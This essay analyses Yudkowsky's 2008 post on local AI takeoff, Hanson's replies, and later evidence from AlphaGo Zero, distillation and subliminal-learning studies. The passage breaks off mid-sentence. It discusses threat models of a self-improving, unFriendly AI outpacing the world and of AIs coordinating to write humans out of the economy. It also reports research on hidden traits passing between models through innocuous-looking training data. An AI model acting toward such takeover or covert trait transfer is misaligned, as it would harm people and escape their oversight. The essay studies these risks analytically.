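# Yudkowsky's "Permitted Possibilities, &amp; Locality" and the case for a local AI takeoff

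## The 2008 debate and the futures the post allows

"Permitted Possibilities, & Locality" is a blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 3 December 2008, three weeks into a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced artificial intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky listed which paths of AI development his analysis allowed and which it ruled out. He then argued that a rapid rise in machine intelligence would probably happen inside one AI system and leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to transform the world, but he thought the gains would spread through an economy, as the gains from farming and industry had.

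Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about correcting biases in human belief. It began in November 2006, and they wrote most of its posts. Yudkowsky posted daily from August 2007, then moved to a sister site, Less Wrong, in early 2009. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and previously spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky works on how to build AI whose goals are safe for humans at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. His view of the danger has not softened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the first anniversary of a bestselling book whose title states its thesis. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected the 2008 posts, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

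Hanson opened with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, and then why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, should do any better. On 18 November, in "Setting the Stage", he listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that someone should be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed modestly about how it would arrive. Hanson expected emulations first, human brains scanned and run as software, in perhaps two to six decades. Yudkowsky thought programmers would write an AI directly before then.

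The large disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to" put it above 10%. In his reply under the post, Yudkowsky did not address the figure and credited the underlying idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in which a smart mind makes itself smarter.

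Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected rapid change, but they disagreed about whether it would be local. Yudkowsky wrote that most people who object to his scenario object to the "fast" part, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part. Hanson counted four past jumps in the rate of growth (animal brains, humans, farming, industry) and extrapolated to a fifth, which would take a few years at most and leave output doubling every week to month. Scott Alexander's later retelling, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Hanson as expecting gradual change, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. That is fair to the mechanism Hanson had in mind, but it understates how fast he expected change to be.

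### Recursion and the number k

The disputed event is called FOOM, which Yudkowsky defined in "Recursive Self-Improvement" two days before the post on permitted possibilities. He expected AI capability to rise over weeks or hours, while others spoke of years or decades. The result would be a system "way the hell smarter than anything else around" that could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

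Recursion was supposed to drive a local takeoff. If a capable enough AI is asked for a chess program, it will write one, much as a human programmer would, and be no better at thinking afterwards. But if it is asked for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and its own memory runs on the old one, it can install the new algorithm and think better from then on, including about the next improvement. On Yudkowsky's account, humans have never had this loop, because writing and science changed what people knew and how they found things out but left the brain roughly as it was.

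He illustrated the effect with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows by $10 each year, so y = mt, where m is the yearly payment and t is the number of years. If the owner instead buys more bonds with every payment, the yearly return depends on how much has already accumulated. The equation becomes dy/dt = my, where m is now the rate of interest. Starting from y = 1, its solution is y = e^(mt), which is compound interest. On $100 at 10%, spending the interest yields $300 over thirty years, and reinvesting it every year yields about $1,645.

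The bond explains why past trends might be a poor guide once AI does AI research, though Yudkowsky said he did not think such equations could describe a real self-improving AI. It has no threshold, because any positive m gives endless growth, so he took one from nuclear physics.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of further fissions that each fission causes is called k. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of graphite and uranium, layer by layer, until k could pass 1, and then drew out the last control rod in steps. The radiation rose and levelled off after each step until the final one, when it kept climbing. With k at 1.0006, the pile's output doubled every two minutes.

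After n generations of fission, output is kⁿ times what it was, so a doubling takes ln 2 / ln k generations, or about 1,156 for k = 1.0006. If k is 0.9994, output halves over the same number of generations and the reaction dies away. Generations in Fermi's pile averaged about a tenth of a second, because the chain reaction depended partly on neutrons released late, as the products of fission decayed. A "prompt critical" mass can sustain the reaction with only the neutrons released immediately. If each generation lasts some 87 microseconds, a k of 1.0006 doubles the output in a tenth of a second, the figure Yudkowsky gave in the December post for an accident with plutonium. A tiny difference in k can therefore determine whether the reaction runs away, and shorter generations leave less time to respond.

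Yudkowsky used k for the average number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI sets off. He called the analogy to nuclear fission inexact because every fission is much like the last, whereas nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. An AI's k would therefore be a rough average over a series of different inventions.

### "Flatline or FOOM"

From all this, Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode. He cited real programs that stalled. A compiler that optimizes code can optimize itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never gain again. EURISKO, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb, improved some of them, used the improved rules to make a few more changes, and then stalled. A steady climb at a pace humans could follow would require each gain in ability to be offset by just the right increase in the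 difficulty of the next one. He called this the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought it extremely narrow.

The arithmetic of k leaves a little more room for intermediate outcomes than the slogan does. When k is below 1, one improvement sets off a finite series, 1 + k + k² and so on, which sums to 1/(1 − k). The total is two improvements at k = 0.5 and about 1,667 at k = 0.9994. If k is close to 1, a system can therefore improve a great deal before it flatlines.

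Yudkowsky cited evolution as evidence that k would not fall as the AI grew smarter. The human brain is only about three times the size expected for a primate with a human's body, and its prefrontal cortex six times, yet humans can do vastly more than other primates. The later stages of human evolution also did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. Yudkowsky argued that the search for better brains had therefore met no diminishing returns up to the human level. Hanson replied, in the comments on the next day's post, that a factor of four between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to show this. Hanson has a point, because one lineage is thin evidence for a general law of returns, and natural selection works differently from an engineer. Yudkowsky had acknowledged in passing, as one of the loopholes in his case, that intelligent design might meet diminishing returns where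 evolution had not.

Phil, a commenter on *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky's post of 2 December, raised a different objection. Yudkowsky had written there that no mathematics could predict the trajectory of a takeoff, since jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls would upset any model. Phil asked how he could then exclude a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's path is a different problem from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. He argued that a machine might improve at any of a vast range of speeds, a sliver of which would be comfortable for humans, and that he was claiming only that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole."

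That would be a good answer if the AI's speed were drawn at random from the whole range, but Phil replied that it is not. He argued that the human timescale applies from the start, because humans do all the early work on the system, possibly for many years, and it then relies for a time on a human economy to build its parts. Yudkowsky's list of permitted paths includes this kind of development, though he did not think it the most likely.

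### The three paths allowed

On the first path, programmers find tricks that work without understanding why, or while only partly understanding why. They build a mind that is dumber than they are but performs its lower-quality operations much faster. Its k passes 1, and it improves in a cascade to the level of a very smart human. There it gains insight into intelligence itself, and then it improves even faster until it reaches superintelligence. Yudkowsky had already stressed insight in *Hard Takeoff*, where he expected the decisive jump once an AI could do AI theory the way researchers do, and could in effect rewrite the field's textbook as well as its own code. He called the first path the major nightmare scenario for the origin of an "unFriendly" AI, since nobody would have settled the system's goals.

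On the second path, the programmers again have partial insight, but their AI performs a number of tasks very well and cannot handle changing itself, let alone AI theory. It improves fairly smoothly because the researchers keep pushing it, perhaps all the way to the ability of an average human. Yudkowsky added that the system must already use huge amounts of hardware or gain little from more. In *Hard Takeoff* he had argued that a slowly improving AI might cross the threshold just by seizing or renting far more computing power, as a pile of uranium can when more uranium is added. He thought this combination was less likely than the first path but saw nothing that ruled it out, and said it would count as "a hit against me to some degree" if it happened.

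The third path is both a forecast and a recommendation. Programmers with strong insight into intelligence follow an efficient, planned route to build a mind that modifies itself only in ways that are provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic. Yudkowsky could see no other way to get a Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose final goals and behaviour are good for people. The programmers' insight would speed such a system up, but the need for precision would slow it down, since it might have to put off improving itself until somebody had verified its goals.

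### The three paths ruled out

Yudkowsky first rules out a crude self-improving AI, of the kind on the nightmare path, that climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and stops there. By his analysis, its intelligence should be rising fastest around that level. In *Hard Takeoff* he wrote that physics must limit intelligence somewhere, but he saw no reason for the limit to be at the top of the human range.

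Yudkowsky also excluded an AI that its programmers push to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then to that of a "mild transhuman", while it still has no insight into its own workings and sets off no intelligence explosion. This path starts out exactly like the second permitted one but goes further, and the post draws no sharp line between the average human level it permits and the very smart human level it excludes. An observer could not name the day on which Yudkowsky's account failed, but it would have failed by the time the machine was somewhat better than the best humans and still improving smoothly under human direction.

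The last scenario the post excludes is an economy of AIs. It has a large, varied population of AIs rather than a single AI that does everything humans do. Each is at or above human level in the domain its makers built or trained it to handle, and has common sense there, unlike Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. No individual AI is more competent than any one human, though collectively they may be. The AIs trade knowledge and even skills. They, their human owners and the economy around them improve together in a collective FOOM that none could manage alone, and the benefits reach trading partners everywhere, including humans. Growth compounds as it does now, but with a much shorter doubling time.

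The economy of specialists was Yudkowsky's best guess at what Hanson thought most probable for AI, leaving emulations aside. He said that he might well be criticizing a "straw misrepresentation" and would not be surprised if he had got it mostly or entirely wrong. He added that Hanson had done the same to him. Earlier in the debate, Hanson had condensed Yudkowsky's case into three short paragraphs, ending with a single computer that goes in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky regarded a primitive AI's leap to sophistication as one of a larger set of possibilities, though a major one. So Yudkowsky ruled out the economy of specialists, but it is unclear whether Hanson held all of that position.

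Most of his objections to it concern locality and depend on how hard it would be for differently built AIs to exchange what they had learned. The other concerns the shape of the growth curve. Progress already accelerates with human brains held constant, he argued, so feeding it back into the minds that produce it should make growth faster than exponential, rather than just shorten the doubling time. He then allowed that progress might still look exponential over any sufficiently short period, because investment shifts until returns balance, even inside a single mind. The concession is sensible, but it makes this part of the claim hard to test, because a few years of smooth exponential growth would be compatible with both men's views.

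The post does not use the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", which readers may know from later writing on AI risk. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives it a chapter, and it means a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. A company or a government could hold such a lead, with any number of AI systems working for it. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote more narrowly about "a single coherent cognitive system" that rewrites itself, and said much less about the project that owns it. He also did not take being far ahead to imply conquest. Earlier in the debate he had told Hanson that a mind more powerful than every other could still be quite Friendly, if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do.

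## The argument for a local takeoff and Hanson's replies

Yudkowsky began his case against the economy of specialist AIs by describing a human ability as the final product of something like an economy inside the head, in which specialized parts of the brain process information and pass it along. He compared an AI with human-level skill in one demanding field and nothing else to a world economy that could make toasters but no dishwashers or light bulbs. Deep Blue could beat people at chess in its own inhuman way, but research in biology requires long-range planning, new hypotheses and very abstract ideas. Yudkowsky thought a machine able to replace a human in that work could also learn many other jobs.

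Hanson started from a similar picture of the brain and came to the opposite conclusion. In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote that the brain is full of well-honed modules and that most mental tasks use many of them at once. He saw "intelligence" as just a name for being good at many such tasks, so there was no single place to improve it. He thought a system would need better versions of thousands of modules to out-innovate the rest of the world, and that this was far too much for a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets. He compared expecting a local takeoff to hearing, in the year 1000, that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and picturing a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square.

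The toaster argument counts more against narrow AIs than against having many AIs. Humans all have general minds but still specialize and trade, because nobody has time to learn every job. General AIs might do the same, though they would have less need to, since a trained AI, unlike a trained surgeon, can be copied. Yudkowsky therefore needed a separate reason to think that AIs would not pool what they knew.

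### Trading what AIs have learned

Yudkowsky's reason was that AIs would find it hard to exchange cognitive content, and he cited the state of the field in 2008. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of past games, but nobody sold the knowledge that another program had extracted from those games. It was easier to have the new program learn everything again from standard examples. The designs he had seen at conferences on artificial general intelligence differed so much that he could hardly imagine any two of them trading content directly. Even creating a language for them to state plain facts to each other would take an immense amount of work.

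Yudkowsky expected even two AIs running the same source code to have trouble sharing thoughts. If both see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further thoughts on that concept, so their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language." They could match up one concept by looking at the same apple at the same time, and build a common vocabulary from many such matches. He allowed that programmers might deliberately design a family of closely related AIs to share thoughts, and that superintelligences would probably overcome the difficulty in the long run. But he thought growing sophistication would at first make sharing harder, and he was not sure that AIs would get past that stage before a takeoff.

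Hanson answered three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that almost every new technology comes at first in a wide variety of styles and then converges on the design that later seems obvious. His examples of abandoned designs included steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail. Once people build real systems, they learn what works better, and the advantages of using what everyone else uses then lock in that design. He was unimpressed by the variety at AI conferences because visionaries always take incompatible approaches, whereas commercial developers try much harder to match standards. He argued that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can share improvements.

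Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI must start with. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data fed into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby wasn't an example of raw data fed into the right architecture. Hanson replied that a baby's genes also carry a lot of information about which patterns to expect and attend to, and that parents then direct its attention and tell it things. Yudkowsky said this was much like his own picture of an AI, with less built in at the start. Hanson answered that good starting assumptions would not get an AI very far, and that its makers would have to find a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage."

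Yudkowsky expected the disorder of a young field to continue, and Hanson's history of technology is a fair reason to doubt that. A larger gap in the argument is that engineers can learn from one another even if their programs can't easily exchange what they have learned. An engineer can read a rival's paper, hire a rival's employee or study a rival's product, and then rebuild what worked in a quite different design, without any AI having to translate another's concepts. Yudkowsky himself noted that the cheaper computing power gets, the easier it is to share the data and redo the learning. He meant this as a reason why AIs would not buy cognitive content from one another, but it is equally a reason to expect followers to catch up without buying it.

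### Improvements that stay at home

Yudkowsky argued that improvements to an AI's source code would face the same barrier. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to "a friend who happens to be written on different source code." He granted that abstract insights would be easier to share, and that a new general algorithm for a task many minds perform might be well worth selling. But only a few AI algorithms had come into general use by 2008, so most improvements would stay with the AI that made them, along with the further improvements they made possible.

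Hanson replied in 2014 that he could not see what would let one small team outpace everyone else put together. Teams that improve software usually sell access to it, which pays for their next project and lets others build on the result. A project that keeps its gains to itself denies them to rivals but gives up that income. Outsiders are also trying to innovate, and if better software helps them write more software nearly as much as it helps the project, the feedback gives the project little advantage. Hanson had already written in "Wrapping Up", his post of 7 December 2008, that he expected leaks and shared sources to limit the gap between developers, and had suggested that those who feared losing the race could exchange shares with one another.

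Yudkowsky did not think the AIs could trade code improvements among themselves before a takeoff began. To fit another AI's improvement into its own design, an AI would have to understand what the improvement was for and how to engineer it. An AI that could do that could already do AI theory, the ability he expected to set off the fastest part of a FOOM. Many such AIs could trade improvements without any of them taking off only if the takeoff were somehow delayed.

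This argument assumes that the AIs have to do the trading, but programmers already transfer improvements between programs that understand nothing. It also assumes that the ability to do AI theory is enough. An AI that does theory about as well as an ordinary researcher adds one researcher to the field. It would need great speed, many copies or unusual talent to contribute more. Yudkowsky had speed in mind, since transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire.

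If humans set the pace of the early work, as the commenter Phil had argued, rivals would have time to catch up before takeoff. Yudkowsky later leaned towards an earlier start, which would leave them less time. *New report*, his 2013 announcement of a technical report, lists the minimal conditions for a FOOM as a "great open uncertainty" and describes I. J. Good's starting point, an "ultraintelligent" machine, as probably far above what is necessary.

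### Humans in an economy of AIs

Yudkowsky then supposed that he was wrong about sharing, and that AIs exchanged content, code and insights so freely that most of each one's progress came from outside. "The humans are not out of the woods," he wrote. Engineers would struggle to apply the AIs' discoveries to an emulated brain, a mass of undocumented code that nobody designed for upgrades. Biological neurons would still run at no more than a hundred cycles per second. Humans would be like a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt any of the new technologies.

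An economist might reply that, by Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is worse at everything, because the weaker side can do what it is least bad at and free the stronger side's time. Yudkowsky pointed out that by the same theorem unemployment should not exist. It exists partly because training a worker, supervising the work and checking the results sometimes costs an employer more than the work is worth. If AIs came to think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, none of them would spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to a human and then wait even longer for an answer that was probably wrong.

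In "Wrapping Up" Hanson argued that AIs would leave humans alone, a more modest claim than that humans would keep pace with them. He wrote that humans cooperate on the largest scales because they are risk averse, fighting destroys the resources at stake, and institutions such as property rights enforce deals. In his view, AIs would need such institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and attacking humans would threaten those institutions. He also wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any plausible harm their creations did, as he would require of people who raise pit bulls.

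Yudkowsky replied in the comments that human economies depend on more than this. Evolution gave people a sense of honour and of group morality, and without these they would have to spend vastly more on policing each other. He thought AIs with no innate regard for humans would face only a "trivial coordination problem" in writing slow, defenceless people out of the system. Hanson said most economists would disagree. He conceded that truly selfish agents would have to spend more on cooperating locally, but thought they would find large-scale cooperation just as easy as humans do. He also thought they could not easily exterminate humans while preserving the institutions they relied on, and asked why an AI should be wholly selfish just because nobody had explicitly designed it to be friendly.

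History only partly supports Hanson's argument. Colonial powers carefully maintained property law among their own citizens while taking land from people outside it. Humans would be safe if AIs regarded an attack on humans as a precedent for attacks on one another, but AIs could easily distinguish themselves from creatures so unlike them. Hanson also does not promise that humans will stay in charge. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports Hanson's prediction that artificial life will eventually conquer the earth, though not necessarily within our lifetimes, and that the planet's future rulers are unlikely to be very similar to us.

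None of this depends on a takeoff being local. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would not zoom ahead of each other than to argue that they would not, as a group, zoom ahead of humans. He was right, so someone can reject the local takeoff and still share much of his worry.

### Growth loops and hockey sticks

Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that growth should be faster than exponential once its products do the research. In "True Sources of Disagreement", on 8 December, he restated a simple model. Suppose that computer speed grows as e^y, where y is the time researchers have spent thinking, and that the researchers run on the computers they design. If t is time on the wall clock, then dy/dt = e^y, because the researchers think e^y times as fast as they did at first. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant, so their speed is 1/(C − t).

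When humans do the research, computer speed doubles every eighteen months for as long as the trend lasts. If the researchers speed up along with their machines, the first doubling takes about thirteen months, the next six and a half, and the one after that a little over three. The formula gives an infinite speed after about 26 months. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, and said the curve would hold only for as long as the ordinary exponential would have.

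Hanson had given his view of such models in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" on 4 December. The title refers to the sales forecasts of dot-com start-ups, which stayed flat and then shot up. He imagined a firm that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all fall into two classes. In the slow class investors lose most of their million dollars, and in the fast class they soon make billions, so the venture looks excellent even if the fast class has only a 0.1% chance of being right. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, however many models allow for such returns, and he thought "flatline or FOOM" made the same mistake.

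He added that growth loops are common. Larger populations contain more inventors, and cheaper transport allows a more specialized economy, which in turn produces better transport. Dozens of such factors reinforce each other, yet he wrote in "Wrapping Up" that "usually it all adds up to exponential growth", with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can model infinite growth by picking two factors that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. A real FOOM would need a loop much stronger than the forces opposing it.

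Yudkowsky answered that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, do take off, so no universal law rules it out. He also thought that many of the diminishing returns in human economies come from bad incentives, unwieldy organizations and regulation, none of which would hamper a single mind. Hanson replied that returns diminish because people make the easiest gains first, which has nothing to do with bad management. His argument seems stronger to me for research, where later discoveries often take more work than earlier ones, but it doesn't follow that the work required will grow fast enough to cancel a large increase in the researchers' speed.

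The speed of growth matters more to whether a takeoff is local than Hanson allowed, though the shape of the curve does not decide the question. Suppose that every developer improves at the same exponential rate and the leader is four weeks ahead. If capability doubles every fifteen years, roughly the pace at which Hanson said the world economy grows, the leader's advantage is less than half a percent. If it doubles every month, the advantage is nearly a factor of two, and if it doubles every week, a factor of sixteen. Hanson himself forecast a doubling time of a week to a month for the next era of growth. Even a sixteenfold advantage over the nearest rival is far from outweighing the whole world, and it shrinks if the rival can copy faster than it can invent, as Hanson thought it could. He expected the next jump to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information resembled the one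 between humans and chimpanzees more than those that farming and industry had met.

### Architecture against content

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", and he traced the disagreement to whether an AI's quality depends more on its content or its architecture. He used "content" for a system's small, modular features and "architecture" for its most important and least modular ones. He asked readers to imagine many developers with real customers, who mostly follow common standards, share content, and improve their AIs by adding more of it. The whole sector might grow very quickly, but it would be hard for one project to get vastly ahead. For one project to do so, architecture would have to matter a great deal, and somebody would have to find the necessary insights in quick succession.

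Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and so gives it just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. He thought a factor of a million would be "nowhere near enough" and that a local takeoff needed many more insights, or much more powerful ones.

Whether a millionfold gain is enough depends on the starting point, which he did not specify. If the system begins with the output of one competent researcher, twenty doublings give it the output of a million, far more than any company employs. If it begins at a millionth of a researcher's output, the same twenty doublings only bring it to the output of one person. Hanson was describing an AI that starts out weak and unnoticed, which is closer to the second case. His stronger point was that he had seen no such chain of insights in AI research,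 only "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts" in systems that had too little content.

Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. His standard example was the Bayes net, a way to represent what causes what and update beliefs accordingly. He admitted that he had not argued much for this view on the blog. The day after "Wrapping Up", he reported that he had worn himself out on a walk asking why he believed that so much of the AI problem depended on large insights, and how much of it was "unavoidable nitty-gritty". Hanson had told him that "some systems can just be a mass of details." Much of the case for locality therefore rested on an intuition about how minds work, and Hanson's experience of the field suggested the opposite.

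Six years later Hanson had not changed his mind. He wrote in 2014 that, as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He made an exception for emulations. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so he could at least see how the last few improvements might bring a sudden gain.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar argument about AI itself in 2025. He expects a kind of AI different from today's language models to go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability with very little research. A single group could do that research before others noticed, and the takeoff would be sharp and local even if the AI never improved its own code. This avoids the weakest part of Yudkowsky's case because it doesn't depend on whether AIs can trade improvements. But if so little research is needed, a rival who learned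 the main idea could also catch up quickly. The leader would have to keep the idea secret or turn a short head start into a lasting advantage before anyone else repeated the work. New techniques also tend to be useful while they are still crude, which attracts competitors early, whereas Byrnes's scenario requires this one to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished.

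## Experiments on learning alone and sharing between AI systems

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its program AlphaGo Zero had learned to play the board game Go far better than any human without seeing any human games. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the result, which bears on whether an AI can progress quickly without importing what others have learned. Researchers have since begun to use language models to test the separate question of whether AIs could import this knowledge if they tried.

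### Learning without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. The program used one neural network to estimate, from the board position, how promising each move was and who would win. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network, and this search usually found better moves than the network did alone. Training then brought the network's estimates closer to the search's choices and the game's actual result, and the improved network guided a stronger search in the next round of games.

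Training reduces (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the game's actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the result the network predicted, π is the search's probability for each move, and p is the network's. The first term is smallest when the predicted result matches the actual one, and the second when the network's move probabilities match the search's.

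The program began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after months of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network played better at first and always predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

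Silver and colleagues also measured how much the architecture mattered by training several networks on the same games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games), and combining two networks into one added around 600 more. Human knowledge gave no lasting advantage in Go. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, finished 327 points above AlphaGo Master, which had the same basic algorithm and architecture but also used human games and hand-made features.

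Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), which his institute MIRI published, he pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. One laboratory had built it with a simple design, whereas Hanson expected AI developers to depend on components from many specialized companies. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of the gains, which had come without any recursive self-improvement. He also acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI.

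Hanson replied that the dispute was about one system outgrowing the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one of many simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that outperform people at particular jobs. Because most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, he thought one more such tool was little evidence about whether a handful would ever be enough to build a system that broad. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that were both strong and broad, and the human brain was the only candidate he could name.

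His objection to generalizing from Go was sound. The rules of Go let a program play millions of games and determine with certainty who won each one, and few jobs allow that. But his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks far too long.

Language models are much closer to the broad systems Hanson had in mind, and they partly match what both he and Yudkowsky expected. One fairly simple architecture handles law, chemistry and programming without a separate module for each. But a language model first learns by predicting an enormous amount of human-written text, which is much like inheriting the human content that Hanson said an AI would need. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek showed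 with R1-Zero that a model could become far better at mathematics this way without human-written solutions to imitate, though it too had started from human text. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, this is close to how AlphaGo Zero learned. The method is harder to apply when the only test is a slow experiment or a customer's opinion.

### How one model teaches another

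Distillation is the usual way to move an ability from one AI to another. A researcher sends a large set of prompts to a "teacher" model, collects its answers and throws out the bad ones. A "student" model then predicts each remaining answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's tokens more likely. This doesn't use the teacher's parameters, so the two models can have quite different designs.

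Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, distinguish this "hard-label" method from a "soft-label" one, in which the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%, a hard label contains only the word the teacher chose, while soft labels contain all three numbers. Soft-label training shrinks the gap between the two models' probabilities, usually measured as the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is one model's probability for a token and q is the other's. The sum is zero only when the models agree. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities at each step.

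Hard-label distillation works across different designs only because it goes through text. The student has to build its own concepts because it doesn't receive the teacher's in the form the teacher uses. Yudkowsky's premise about trading content therefore still holds, but a follower can work around this limit by relearning from a leader's answers.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Testing Yudkowsky's premise requires training text whose content does not convey what is being learned. Alex Cloud and colleagues provided such a test in 2025, when they described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats, asks it to continue lists of random numbers, and discards answers containing anything but numbers. The researcher then trains a student model on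 the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. After this training, the student often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

The same thing can happen with a skill. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count the letters in a string of words, then trained a student from the same base model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the researchers confined the training of both models to one type of layer. A control student, trained on answers from a teacher with no counting practice, stayed at 26.6%. When the researchers trained a student from a different base model, Nemotron, on the counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained directly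 on counting problems.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to a shared starting point. If two models begin with the same parameters, a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any text also tends to move it towards the teacher in other respects. Later results conflict on whether the models must share a base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a little transfer. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen student did so in 57 to 80%.

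Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, mostly on small models. It includes almost exactly the case Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, in which two AIs run the same code but learn separately. They counted a transfer as clear when a student gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control student did. With hard labels, 97% of students that shared a base model with their teacher showed clear transfer, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had the same architecture but different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few of these students gained far more, up to 61 points, so transfer is still possible after separate training, but it is weak and unreliable, much as Yudkowsky expected.

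With soft labels, by contrast, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and models with a common base had no consistent advantage. But soft labels include the probability the teacher assigns to the word "bear", even when the word doesn't appear in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Most of the transfer between these two models had come through their shared vocabulary.

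Even between near-copies, subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its usual opening instruction but only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. They attribute the transfer to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they also found transfer when they trained every parameter of a small model.

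These experiments favour Yudkowsky on content in its native form, though he did not stress the advantage that copying gives a model's owner. Developers can run thousands of copies of one trained model, and those copies all start with the same concepts. What one copy learns is therefore much easier to pass to the others than to a rival's model.

### Translating what a model represents

Yudkowsky had suggested that two AIs might match their concepts by looking at the same apple at the same moment. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that one kind of content, text embeddings, can be matched without a shared example like this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and separately trained models produce lists that look unrelated. Jha and colleagues took a million passages for one model and a million different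 ones for another, and trained a translator without information about which embeddings meant the same thing.

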